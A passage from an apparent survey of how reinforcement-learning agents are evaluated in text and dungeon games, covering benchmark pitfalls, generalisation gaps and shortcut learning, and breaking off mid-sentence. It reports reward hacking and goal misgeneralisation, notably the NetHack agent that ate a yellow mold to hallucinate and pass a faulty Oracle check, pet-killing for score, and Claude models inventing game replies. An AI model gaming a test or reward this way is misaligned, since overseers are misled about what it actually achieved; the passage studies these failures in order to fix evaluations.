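Leaving out games can also raise an average score. The DRRN scored nothing in eight of the games in the 2019 results, and dropping them would raise its average from 10.7% to about 13.7%. The 2021 experiment left such games out, as Yao and colleagues disclose in a footnote. On the twelve games that remained, the 2019 scores average 16.4%, so the choice of games accounts for more than half of the apparent improvement from 10.7% in 2019 to 21% in 2021. The omission is reasonable for comparing versions of one agent, because a game in which every version scores zero does not help distinguish them. It is misleading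 only if someone compares the resulting average with one from a different set of games.

Sometimes the gaps are in a single column, as in Guo and colleagues' results, where dashes mark the games that KG-A2C did not play. They also count how many games each agent won, which is unfair to KG-A2C because it could not win games it did not play. Normalised scores can also include points the agent did not earn. *Advent* starts the player with 36 points out of 350, so an agent that does nothing scores about 10%.

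The small number of runs makes all of these problems worse. The inverse-dynamics agent's average maximum score of 87 on *Zork I* has a standard error of about 17. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 162, if the scores are roughly normal. CALM's main result averages five runs per game, but each of its variants had only one run per game, so small differences between the variants are not informative.

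Some tables also compare agents tested under different conditions. In the 2019 comparison, NAIL played each game for a single episode without training, while the DRRN's score came from the end of 1.6 million steps on that game. The template agents also had a less visible advantage, because only valid commands counted towards their limit of 100 steps. They could enter any number of failed commands without using up steps, whereas a human player who mistypes in *Zork I* may use up the lantern's battery. Hausknecht and colleagues warned that the agents differed too much for direct comparison and offered the scores as reference points for each type of agent.

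### When the aids are justified

Researchers have good reasons to give agents the valid-action list. Without it, KG-A2C scored zero on *Zork I*, and researchers can learn very little from comparing agents that all score zero. The list also lets them study one difficulty at a time. A researcher studying how well an agent plans over a hundred steps may not care whether it can guess that the game accepts "push rug" but not "shove carpet aside".

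TALES also uses an aid of this kind. When asked to type a command, several recent Claude models often invented the game's reply and further turns as well, and then treated these as fact. For Claude Opus 4.8, this reduced the average best score on a set of matched Jericho runs from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues therefore had these models submit each command through a separate tool. They reported this and tested the tool's effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which did not need it. The overall score was 60.4 without the tool and 61.2 with it, a difference within the variation between seeds. The tool fixed a problem with the format of the answers without giving the models any information about the games.

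Giving agents aids such as a list of valid actions is defensible if researchers disclose the aids and compare agents that have the same ones. Hausknecht and colleagues listed the aids each agent used and asked others to do the same. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht did so, and noted that TDQN, the main baseline for KG-A2C, had the same aids. Cui and colleagues also ask for better documentation and do not want to ban aids.

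A comparison with people would fail the second condition. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht had ten people who were familiar with text games play *Zork I* for the first time. Five reached about 40 points before a troll killed them, three died with between 5 and 15, and two reached around 70. KG-A2C's 34 points are close to the typical human score, but the people had no valid-action list, and the agent had already played the game thousands of times.

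## Training on many games, and games whose rules must be read

Changing the seed or removing the valid-action list makes a single game harder to memorise, but the agent is still tested on the game it trained on. Hausknecht and colleagues proposed using separate games for training and testing, which may take thousands of games. Writing that many by hand would be too much work, so most researchers who have tried this approach generate them with a program.

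### The generalisation gap

Suppose an agent trains on a set of generated games, $G_{\text{train}}$, and then plays held-out games from the same generator, $G_{\text{test}}$, without learning any further. With $J(g)$ for its average normalised score in game $g$, the generalisation gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|G_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{g \in G_{\text{train}}} J(g) \;-\; \frac{1}{|G_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{g \in G_{\text{test}}} J(g)$$

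Here is an invented example with three agents that cook meals in generated houses:

| Agent | Training houses | New houses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorised a route for each house | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Follows recipes, with some mistakes | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| Types at random | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

An agent that memorises routes has the highest training score, while one that types at random has the smallest gap between its training score and its score in new houses. The agent that follows the recipe ranks first only on the score in new houses, so the gap means little without that score. When one DRRN was trained on all of Madotto and colleagues' cooking games, its gap was only one point because it had learned so little.

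The number of held-out games matters too. If scores have a standard deviation of about 40 points across games, an average over 20 games has a standard error of $40/\sqrt{20} \approx 9$ points. With 500 games, the standard error is under 2 points.

### How many levels it takes

The clearest measurements come from a video game. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting an obstacle. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on different numbers of generated levels and tested them on new ones. They used a small image-processing network and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, in training and then in new levels, averaged over five repetitions:

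| Training levels | Small network | Gap | Deeper network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks score almost perfectly in training but fail a third of the new levels. As training levels are added, the small network's training score falls by ten points while its score on new levels rises by twenty. Anyone choosing between these agents by training score would pick the one that generalises worst, and single-game experiments provide only a training score.

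Other games need more levels. In randomly generated mazes, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes and still 12 points with 16,000. With 128,000 mazes, it had closed.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap without adding levels. They kept the training set at 500 levels and sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, much as sticky actions do. This improved performance on new levels more than any standard method against overfitting, such as penalising large weights. But they cite an earlier study of mazes in which sticky actions and random starting points often failed to prevent memorisation. They suspect that reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used the standard methods because these bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

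### Coins and recipes

The usual generator for text games is *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018). Users can write games by hand or have the program build them, and can set the parameters separately for training and test games.

Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018), in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, used TextWorld to make Coin Collector, in which the player walks through a chain of rooms to reach a coin. They trained agents on up to 500 games with a shortest route of length ten. After training on 500 easy games, which have no dead ends, the agents could almost perfectly solve new easy games with routes three times as long. Madotto and colleagues later ran their search program on games of this type.

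In the hard games, every room on the route has two dead ends attached. All the agents memorised the 500 training games, and their rewards on new games began to fall while their training rewards were still rising. Yuan and colleagues therefore used a separate validation set to decide which version of each agent to test. The chosen version of one agent was nearly perfect on new hard games, although it saw only the current text and its own previous command.

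That was surprising for a game meant to require memory, so Yuan and colleagues looked at pairs of consecutive commands. Apart from backing out of dead ends, the agent always tried the exits in anti-clockwise order. This is the same as following one wall through a maze, and it works in every hard game because the maps contain no loops.

Wall-following is a general strategy, but it is a shortcut if the intended skill is remembering where one has been. In a house with a loop, the agent could walk in circles, whereas a player who remembered the route would notice. The agent also needs to read very little, only enough to recognize dead ends and the coin. Held-out games did not reveal any of this because, like the training games, they had no loops.

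Cooking games demand more reading because the player first has to find the recipe in a cookbook. Microsoft Research ran a competition with these games in 2019 and described the results in *First TextWorld Problems, the competition*. Sixteen teams trained their agents on 4,440 games. The final test used 514 hidden games with different houses and recipes, and some foods that never appeared in training.

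Small details in the text can decide whether a player wins or loses these games. *LeDeepChef* (Adolphs and Hofmann, 2019) describes a game in which the recipe calls for a sliced and fried red hot pepper, and the pepper on the counter is already sliced and fried. The player would have to fry a raw pepper, but frying this one again burns it and loses the game. The 2021 experiment with random codes did not include small edits like this that change the correct command. A high score over hundreds of new games with such details is much better evidence of reading than any score on *Zork I*.

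The winning agent, by Pedro Lima, earned 91.9% of the available points, and the agent by Adolphs and Hofmann came second with 85.6%. The organisers lowered the scores of agents that used aids. Both agents used the game's command templates and automatic descriptions of the room and inventory, so their official scores were 70.8% and 65.9%.

The winner's method weakens the result a little. In *First TextWorld Challenge*, Lima explains that the agent learned from the correct solutions TextWorld supplies for the training games, not from points, and used the pretrained language model BERT to judge whether a command was the right one. The organisers ran each test game ten times, and if a command killed the player, the agent avoided that command in that situation in later runs. A mistake that might otherwise have ruined all ten runs could then ruin only one, so the 91.9% score partly reflects learning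 during the test.

Adolphs and Hofmann trained their agent on points but gave it a separate module that compares the recipe with the inventory and works out which steps remain. They trained this module on recipes with many extra foods from a public database. The module, which they designed for this family of games, handles much of the reading.

Microsoft Research acknowledges that the winning agent probably found a simple general strategy, and says the fault lies with the games for allowing one. Madotto and colleagues divided the cooking games into training and test sets differently. According to *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021), such differences make results hard to compare.

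### More games, or better reading?

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on whether agents that do badly on new games need more training games or a better way of extracting information from text. Its agent, GATA, builds a graph of objects and their relations from the text and updates it as it plays. The paper compares GATA with an agent that has only the text and with one that gets the true graph from the game engine instead of the text.

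The agents trained on either 20 or 100 cooking games for each of four difficulty levels, and on a mixture of the levels. These are the average scores on held-out games over the five settings, with GATA in its best version:

| What the agent receives | 20 training games | 100 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Text and its own graph (GATA) | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| True graph, no text | 41.8% | 70.0% |

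Training on five times as many games helped the agent with the true graph greatly, but the other two only slightly. The text agents had trouble working out the state of the game from its descriptions, and this limited them more than the number of games did. But part of the 70% arises because the true graph also includes things the player has not yet seen.

Adhikari and colleagues report that GATA beat the text agent by 24.2% on average. This figure is an average of relative improvements, and about three-fifths of it comes from one setting with 20 training games, where the score rose from 16.7% to 41.7%. The average absolute gain was about 5 percentage points. The result is suggestive at best because each difficulty level had only 20 test games.

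### Shortcuts that work in every game

Adding games removes some shortcuts and leaves others untouched, for a simple reason. Suppose a rule such as "the treasure is in the cellar" holds in a share $q$ of the games that a generator can produce. The probability that it holds in all $n$ training games is

$$q^n$$

For $q = 0.9$, the chance that the rule holds in every training game is 12% with 20 games and about 0.003% with 100, so an agent trained on 100 games will almost certainly meet a counterexample. For $q = 1$, the chance is 100% for any number of games. The rule then also holds in every held-out game, so it adds nothing to the generalisation gap.

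CoinRun has such a rule, because Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every level. The deeper network's gap of 0.3 points therefore doesn't prove that it had learned to collect coins. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, and the agents mostly ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

A test that moves the coin can still miss the problem if it doesn't compare the agent with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the moved coin in 59% of the levels, compared with 55.5% for the baseline agent. A character that runs to the right will often bump into a coin on the way. The agent did not seek out the coin, and its small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

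A small change to the training levels can fix the problem when the designer knows which pattern to break. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over the rightmost fifth of the level.

The shortcut was harder to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So there is no general figure for how much variation is enough.

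Sometimes training leaves the goal ambiguous. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent could not have learned whether the colour or the shape mattered from more mazes with yellow lines.

What do text-game generators leave constant? In the cooking games, quite a lot:

- Every game begins with the same instruction to look for the cookbook in the kitchen.
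- Points always come from collecting ingredients, preparing them, and making and eating the meal.
- The same 31 command templates cover all the games.
- Frying always needs a stove, and slicing always needs a knife.
- In the version in *TextWorldExpress* (2022), a faster simulator, ingredients lie in typical places such as the fridge, the pantry or the garden.

An agent can learn to pair the labels "fry" and "stove", and the pairing will always work in games where that rule is fixed. It is hard to call this a shortcut in an ordinary kitchen, since human cooks know it too. But in a house with a broken stove and a note on the wall about a working fireplace, a player who read the note would use the fireplace, while an agent relying on the pairing would still try the stove. To test for this difference, a game generator has to vary the rules as well as the rooms.

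### Rules that change every time

Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, built a game in which the rules change in every episode. The name is short for Read to Fight Monsters. The player moves around a small grid with two monsters and two items, and gets a goal and a document. In one example, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The player has to work through the following steps:

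1. The document lists goblins among the members of the Order of the Forest.
2. One of the monsters on the grid is a fire goblin, so that is the target.
3. According to the document, "fanatical" weapons defeat fire monsters.
4. There is a fanatical sword on the grid, so the player must pick it up and then attack the goblin.

In the next episode, goblins may belong to another team and fanatical weapons may work only against poison. The program draws these assignments at random, and none of those used in training appear in the test.

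Zhong and colleagues did not include an agent without the document in their main comparison, but simple arithmetic can stand in for it. Such an agent has to guess one of two items and one of two monsters, so it wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

On the simplest version of the game, a plain convolutional network that received the document won 25% of the test games, so the document did not help it. Several intermediate models won about 49%. They often picked up a random item and then attacked the right monster, so they were using only half of the document. The full model, txt2π, uses the grid to decide which parts of the document matter and uses the document to interpret the grid. It won 84% of games in training and 83% of games with new rules.

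The 83% win rate is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Some runs probably learned to use the whole document while others got stuck winning about half their games. People can consistently win the hardest version, which has moving monsters and longer chains of clues. Even after training on easier versions first, txt2π won only 61% of these games in training and 43% with new rules.

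In *RTFM*, a single random code for each whole document would be useless to an agent, because there are more than 15 billion possible documents and the agent would almost never see the same code twice. But if each word had its own random code, so that "goblin" had the same code in the document and on the grid, an agent could still match the two and follow the chain of clues. *RTFM* therefore requires an agent to use the document, but not to know what words like "goblin" mean.

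### Words that do not match the symbols

Messenger, a grid game presented in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021), removes that easy match. The player has to fetch a message and bring it to a goal without touching an enemy. A plane, a mage or a dog can have any of these three roles. Each appears on the grid as an arbitrary symbol, and the player can learn which role it has only from a short manual. Crowd workers wrote the 5,316 descriptions used in the manuals, so a plane may be called an "airliner" or a "flying machine".

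In the test games, whatever carries the message or serves as the goal never had that role in training. For example, if the dog is the goal in a test game, it was never the goal in training, so an agent that has memorised roles will go to the wrong place.

Hanjie and colleagues' own agent, EMMA, makes such memorising difficult. For each thing on the grid, EMMA forms a query vector $q_e$ from its symbol and compares it with a key vector $k_i$ for each description. It then replaces the symbol with a weighted mixture of the descriptions' contents $v_i$:

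$$x_e = \sum_i \gamma_i v_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\exp\left(q_e \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(q_e \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The part of the network that chooses moves receives only $x_e$. It might learn to approach anything that the manual describes as the goal, but it cannot learn to approach dogs, because it never receives the dog's symbol.

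The easiest stage has three things on the grid, none of which move, and the player has to touch the right one. These are the shares of games won:

| Agent | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Roles given as codes, no manual | 89% | 18% |
| txt2π | 98% | 2.5% |
| Matching by word counts | 84% | 66% |
| EMMA | 88% | 85% |
| Given the correct matches | 97% | 97% |

Of these agents, txt2π has the highest training score and the lowest score on new games. It wins 2.5% of new games, far below the third it would win by touching one of the three at random. This suggests that txt2π had learned who plays which role in the training games and kept acting on that when the manual contradicted it. The same model won 83% of new games in the simplest version of *RTFM*, where the document uses the same words as the grid.

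The agent with codes is the closest equivalent of the 2021 hash agent. It received no English, only the symbols of the things in each role. As in the single-game experiments, codes were enough for the training games, but the agent failed on new ones. This does not quite prove that the words were needed, because the codes contained all the information required to win. The network could have learned to go to whatever was in the goal slot, but it memorised combinations instead. A closer control would keep EMMA's design and replace each word in the manual with a random code.

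The agent that matches by word counts relies on a subtler shortcut. If the word "plane" tends to appear in the manual whenever a certain symbol is on the grid, the word probably refers to that symbol, and the agent can learn this by counting. Hanjie and colleagues designed some training games so that certain things always appeared together, which meant the counts could not show which word went with which symbol. The agent won 51% of those games and 97% of the other training games. EMMA won almost equally often in both.

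EMMA and the word-counting agent were also tested with manuals edited after training, in a harder stage where the entities move. EMMA won 85% of new games with the original manuals and 75% when the manuals used synonyms it had not seen in training. The word-counting agent fell from 41% to 8.5% with the same change. EMMA reads the manual through a frozen BERT model, which presumably already represents the synonyms as similar.

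Deleting one description at random did much more damage, reducing EMMA's win rate to 33%. A careful reader could still have won by inferring the third character's role from the other two. EMMA can identify a character's role from a description, even one in unfamiliar words, but it apparently can't work out a role by elimination.

In the hardest stage, the same character can appear twice, and the manual may describe the mage running away as the goal and the mage chasing the player as an enemy. EMMA won only 10% of the new games, compared with 80% for the agent given the correct matches and 84% for people.

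### Civilization with a shuffled manual

Researchers tried giving an agent meaningless text ten years before the hash agent. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay first published their work on the strategy game *Civilization II* in 2011 and extended it in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014). Their agent simulates 500 short continuations of the game at every step and learns from them which actions improve its position. It can also consult the game's official manual, which contains 2,083 sentences written for human players. For each decision, it picks the sentence that seems most relevant and uses its words as extra inputs when estimating an action's value.

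To check whether the advice mattered, Branavan and colleagues shuffled all the words in the manual and gave the result to the same agent. These are the shares of games won against the built-in computer player within 100 steps:

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Real manual | 53.7% |
| Shuffled manual | 40.3% |
| No text, similar network | 26.1% |
| No text, simpler linear model | 17.3% |

Relative to the similar network without text, the share of the gain that survived shuffling is

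$$\frac{40.3 - 26.1}{53.7 - 26.1} = \frac{14.2}{27.6} \approx 51\%$$

With 200 games per version, this figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even so, a good part of the apparent benefit of reading came from something else.

Branavan and colleagues included the shuffled manual so that the comparison agent's network would be as large as the full agent's. Each sentence acts like a unit that the network can switch on in certain situations, so even a nonsensical sentence can become a useful label for a type of situation. The hash agent used its codes in a similar way. Shuffling also preserves some real information. A jumbled sentence containing "settlers" still matches the game's own label for settlers, which may help the agent select that sentence at suitable moments.

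The remaining 13 points are evidence that the agent used the content of the sentences. Branavan and colleagues also tested this by mixing the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Over the first 25 steps, the agent chose a manual sentence 94% of the time. It chose manual sentences less often after that, but the manual is mostly advice for beginners and is of little use later in the game. An agent that stopped using the text after 50 steps won just as often as one that used it throughout.

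### Is the text too simple?

One objection to *RTFM* and Messenger is that their texts are unlike human writing. In the simplest stages, Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) found in *SILG*, a collection of five such environments, that the texts in both games average about 30 words, with vocabularies of 262 words in *RTFM* and 595 in Messenger. The *Civilization* manual has a vocabulary of 3,638 words. *RTFM* generates its texts from templates, and people wrote Messenger's descriptions by paraphrasing prompts.

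The objection is strong when applied to successes. An agent that wins *RTFM* shows that it can follow a chain of clues through a few lines of formulaic text, but longer texts pose difficulties that these games leave out, such as irrelevant detail and implied meaning. The results in *SILG* support the objection, because several techniques that had brought large gains in one of the five environments made no significant difference in the others. If a result does not carry over from one artificial game to another, it is unlikely to carry over to a novel or a legal contract.

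The simplicity of the text does little to excuse an agent's failures. If txt2π ignores a 30-word manual, a longer one will hardly help. Richer prose does not by itself make a game a better test of reading. *Zork I* has much richer text than either of these games, yet an agent that saw none of its words scored nearly as well as the DRRN. A game tests reading when a player who ignores the text loses, and in *RTFM* such a player loses three times out of four.

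Generated games have also become easy for the best language models. *BALROG* (2024) still included Coin Collector and a cooking game among its tests of such models, but Cui and colleagues report perfect scores on the cooking games, so those games no longer measure differences in reading ability among the best models.

Games could combine human writing with changing rules, though making them would take some labour. TextWorld also accepts games written by hand, so an author could write two versions of the same house. The lantern would keep the grue away in the first version and attract it in the second, and the player could learn which rule applied by reading a letter in the mailbox. An agent that had only learned to turn on the lantern would survive only in the first version.

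## NetHack: shortcuts through the reward instead of the text

Generating new games stops an agent from memorising a route, but it doesn't help if the points reward the wrong behaviour. The clearest examples come from *NetHack*, a 1987 dungeon game played in a text terminal. It is only partly a text game, because the player presses single keys and most of the screen is a map made of typed characters, with @ for the hero and letters for many of the monsters. A line at the top reports events, such as "You kill the newt!"

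The player has to go down through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape from the dungeon and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascension. A player who dies starts again with a new character in a new dungeon.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected the game to learning agents. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every episode, so an agent will almost never see the same situation twice. Küttler and colleagues point out that this rules out Go-Explore, which has to return to places it has already visited. They also trained some agents on a limited set of dungeons and tested them on 100 others. As in CoinRun, the gap between training and test scores shrank as the training set grew, and it was small at 1,000 dungeons. In normal training every dungeon is new, so even the training score measures performance in unfamiliar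 dungeons.

### Points in place of the Amulet

A program can easily detect an ascension, but an agent that never ascends would always get a reward of zero and could not learn which of its choices were better. More than 860 million simulated characters died during Küttler and colleagues' project. At the end of training on the game's score, even the highest-scoring games got no deeper than level 12. Küttler and colleagues therefore recommended comparing agents by that score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold, goes deeper and learns what items do.

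Küttler and colleagues would count NetHack as solved only after an agent ascended ten times in a row with randomly assigned characters, which they did not expect in the foreseeable future. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra ascended once, on its third attempt, in September 2026. It played through a terminal with software it had written for the purpose. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) reported another success in November in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. An agent that starts from random weights would still need a more frequent reward than ascension to learn anything.

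Küttler and colleagues noted that the score is a flawed substitute for winning, since experts can ascend while deliberately keeping it low. Agents also learn to exploit it. The player starts each game with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, and *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that an agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking later kills from the player, but many successful strategies depend on looking after it. The exploit works in every dungeon because the player always starts with a pet.

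### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge ran from June to October 2021, with 483 registered entrants and $20,000 in prizes. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. Teams could train a neural network, write rules by hand or combine the two. Their agents had to play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist. In the final phase, each team could submit three versions, each of which played 4,096 games. The organisers ranked agents by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score.

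No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. AutoAscend, a hand-written program, won with a median of 5,300 points. That was nearly three times the median of the best neural entry, RAPH, which used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. Human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median.

Hambro and colleagues then examined up to 12,288 games for each finalist. Some agents stayed near the top of the dungeon. The first- and third-placed neural entries apparently kept to the first level and left it only by accident, for example by falling through a hole. Staying near the top protects weak characters from dangerous monsters, although they may run out of food and starve. Other agents ended a game once they reached a certain score, which saved time for the remaining games.

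The use of the median helps explain both habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reliably gets 1,000 points by staying on the first level. If it goes down, it gets 5,000 points in 40% of games and dies with 300 in the other 60%. The mean score for going down is

$$0.4 \times 5{,}000 + 0.6 \times 300 = 2{,}180$$

but the median is only 300. The agent that stays upstairs has the lower mean and wins the competition. Likewise, once a game is safely above the median, further points in that game cannot improve the agent's rank unless there is a tie.

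Dharna and colleagues present this as reward hacking, in which many high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters for points. But Hambro and colleagues call the restriction intentional, and hand-written rules controlled exploration in RAPH. So the teams probably chose at least some of the camping, which means people were gaming the benchmark as much as the agents were.

Training on the score does not necessarily produce camping either. Küttler and colleagues' agents reached level 5.4 on average when they played as monks. Klissarov and colleagues' score-trained agent rushed downstairs for the points and gold on new levels before it was strong enough to survive there. Camping and rushing downstairs both earn points, and neither is a good way to ascend, but the camping seems to result more from the ranking rule and the weak characters than from the score itself.

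The score can also rank a loss above a win. According to Hambro and colleagues, a player can ascend, which wins the game, with as few as 12,200 points. When the winning agent played as a Valkyrie, one of the strongest characters, about one in twenty of its games scored over 30,000 without coming close to ascending.

### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

The other *NetHack* case that Dharna and colleagues describe comes from the Motif experiments. One task in the NetHack Learning Environment is to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between levels five and nine. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches her. Küttler and colleagues' agents reached her in only one episode, by luck.

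Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward, based on a language model's opinion of the game's messages. They built it as follows:

1. They collected about ten million observations from games played by another agent, and drew 500,000 pairs from them.
2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read the two messages in each pair and judged which was the better sign of progress, or that neither was. It did not see the map.
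3. A small network learned to give each message $m$ a number $r_\phi(m)$ that fits these judgements. The predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers message 1 to message 2 is

$$P(m_1 \succ m_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(m_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(m_1)} + e^{r_\phi(m_2)}}$$

4. They set the lower-rated half of the rewards to zero and reduced the rest each time a message was repeated within a game. With $N(m)$ for the number of appearances so far, the reward is

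$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

5. They trained a new agent by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of this reward and the reward for finding the Oracle.

The division by $N^3$ limits the reward an agent can collect by triggering the same message repeatedly. However long it continues, its total stays below $1 + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{27} + \dots \approx 1.2$ times the original reward. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division in the score task, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with objects it could not use with its available actions.

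Finding the Oracle earned far more reward than any message. It brought 50 points with a weight of 10, or 500 in total, while a message rated one standard deviation above average brought 0.1 the first time.

The agent succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues give 40%.) Agents trained on the Oracle reward alone made no progress. But when Klissarov and colleagues inspected the successful agent's behaviour, they saw that it almost never went past the first level, where the Oracle cannot be. It had learned to do this instead:

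1. It stayed alive for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made the character hallucinate. In this state, monsters appear on the screen as other creatures.
3. It found another monster and stood near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
4. If it survived for long enough, the monster would at some point look like the Oracle. The environment then declared the task complete, because its test checked only how the neighbouring character appeared.

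The agent was exploiting the environment's own test rather than the language model's reward, but that reward made it good enough to find the exploit. The reward taught the agent to fight and survive. It may also have led the agent towards the mold, because two of the highly rated messages offer the player a corpse to eat. Dharna and colleagues similarly suspect that the extra reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

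Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce bad behaviour together. The name is a little misleading, because the Oracle test was already faulty and agents trained on it alone were too weak to exploit the fault. When the researchers changed the test to count success only if the character was not hallucinating, combining the same two rewards no longer led to this exploit. The agent still found the Oracle in some games, though less often than it had passed the old test.

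Rewording Llama 2's instructions also removed the exploit. The new prompt used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions" for the texts and included a request for comments on uncertainty. An agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. This result is encouraging, but rewording is hard to rely on because nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead to hallucinations. The faulty test was still in place, and a later agent could have exploited it.

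### Why new dungeons do not expose the problem

The hallucinating agent used its input quite well. It had to recognise the right monster among hundreds, eat it at the right moment and then stop attacking. This isn't evidence that it understood English, since arbitrary codes for the mold and the hallucination might have worked just as well. But better reading would not have solved the problem, because an agent that understood every message would have had the same reason to eat the mold.

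Testing on new dungeons would not have revealed the exploit either. The agent was already playing in new dungeons, and they all had the same flaw, as with the coin in CoinRun, so the generalisation gap should be about zero. The exploit can be measured by $P - T$, where $P$ is the share of games in which the environment reports success and $T$ is the share in which the player actually reaches the Oracle. For the hallucinating agent, this difference was nearly 30 percentage points.

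To estimate $T$, researchers need a measure that the agent was not trained on. The deepest level reached would have been enough here, since an agent that stays on level one cannot have found the Oracle. Hambro and colleagues used similar statistics to detect the camping in the Challenge. They compared how often each agent visited each level and how its characters died, which takes much less work than watching thousands of games. They recommend that future competitions use a measure that better reflects progress, perhaps one based on a list of achievements.

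BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page describes another alternative to the score. This measure uses records of human games to estimate a player's chance of winning after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level, which rises as the character grows stronger. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates. This is better than counting points, but an agent could still gain some credit by killing monsters on the upper dungeon levels until its experience level rose. An agent that rushed down could also look better than it was, because people who reach dungeon level ten have usually prepared for it. Reporting the two levels separately would make both behaviors easier to spot.

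Ascension is also a good measure, though it is too rare to train on. The Challenge's organisers were right to rank it first, but it could not separate the agents while they all scored zero. Now that a language model has ascended, ascension can distinguish at least some agents from others.

### Did the agents do what they were asked?

An agent that stays on the first level and kills monsters for points is, in one sense, doing its task. Küttler and colleagues define the score task as collecting points, so an agent that gets a high score this way has done the task well, and not looking for the amulet should not count against it. The Challenge teams were also following published rules.

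The argument is weaker for the Oracle. The task's written description says the agent must reach her, but the code rewarded it for standing next to anything that looked like her, and the agent earned the reward without reaching her. Someone who read only the 30% success rate would have wrongly concluded that the agent could fight its way down at least five levels.

The objection helps identify what to fix. More training on the same reward would probably have made the agent better at finding molds, so the test had to change. Adding the condition about hallucination blocked the one exploit that Klissarov and colleagues knew about. Others may remain, and a lack of known exploits is weak evidence that a test is sound. The environment came out in 2020, but the agents researchers had tried on the Oracle task before Motif were apparently too weak to reveal the flaw.

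## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in one text environment

An agent built on a language model has already learned English before it trains on a game, so it should have less need than a DRRN to treat sentences as arbitrary labels.

In results since 2024, trained language models can handle new rooms and, to some extent, reworded text, while the hash agent could handle neither. But they pick up habits that depend on the layout of the prompt, the names of the commands or the list of valid actions. Agents earn reward for finishing the task, which they can often do without using most of the text they are given.

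### How the training works

The model receives a prompt with the goal, the latest observation and often a list of valid commands. It then writes a command, usually after some reasoning. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make commands from successful attempts more likely, without using Q-values.

In Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a second network predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The difference between the actual reward and this prediction is the advantage $A$. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. With $\rho$ for the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises

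$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 10%, the update gains nothing by pushing it above 12%.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the second network. The model makes $N$ attempts at the same task, and the advantage of attempt $j$ comes from comparing its reward with those of the whole group:

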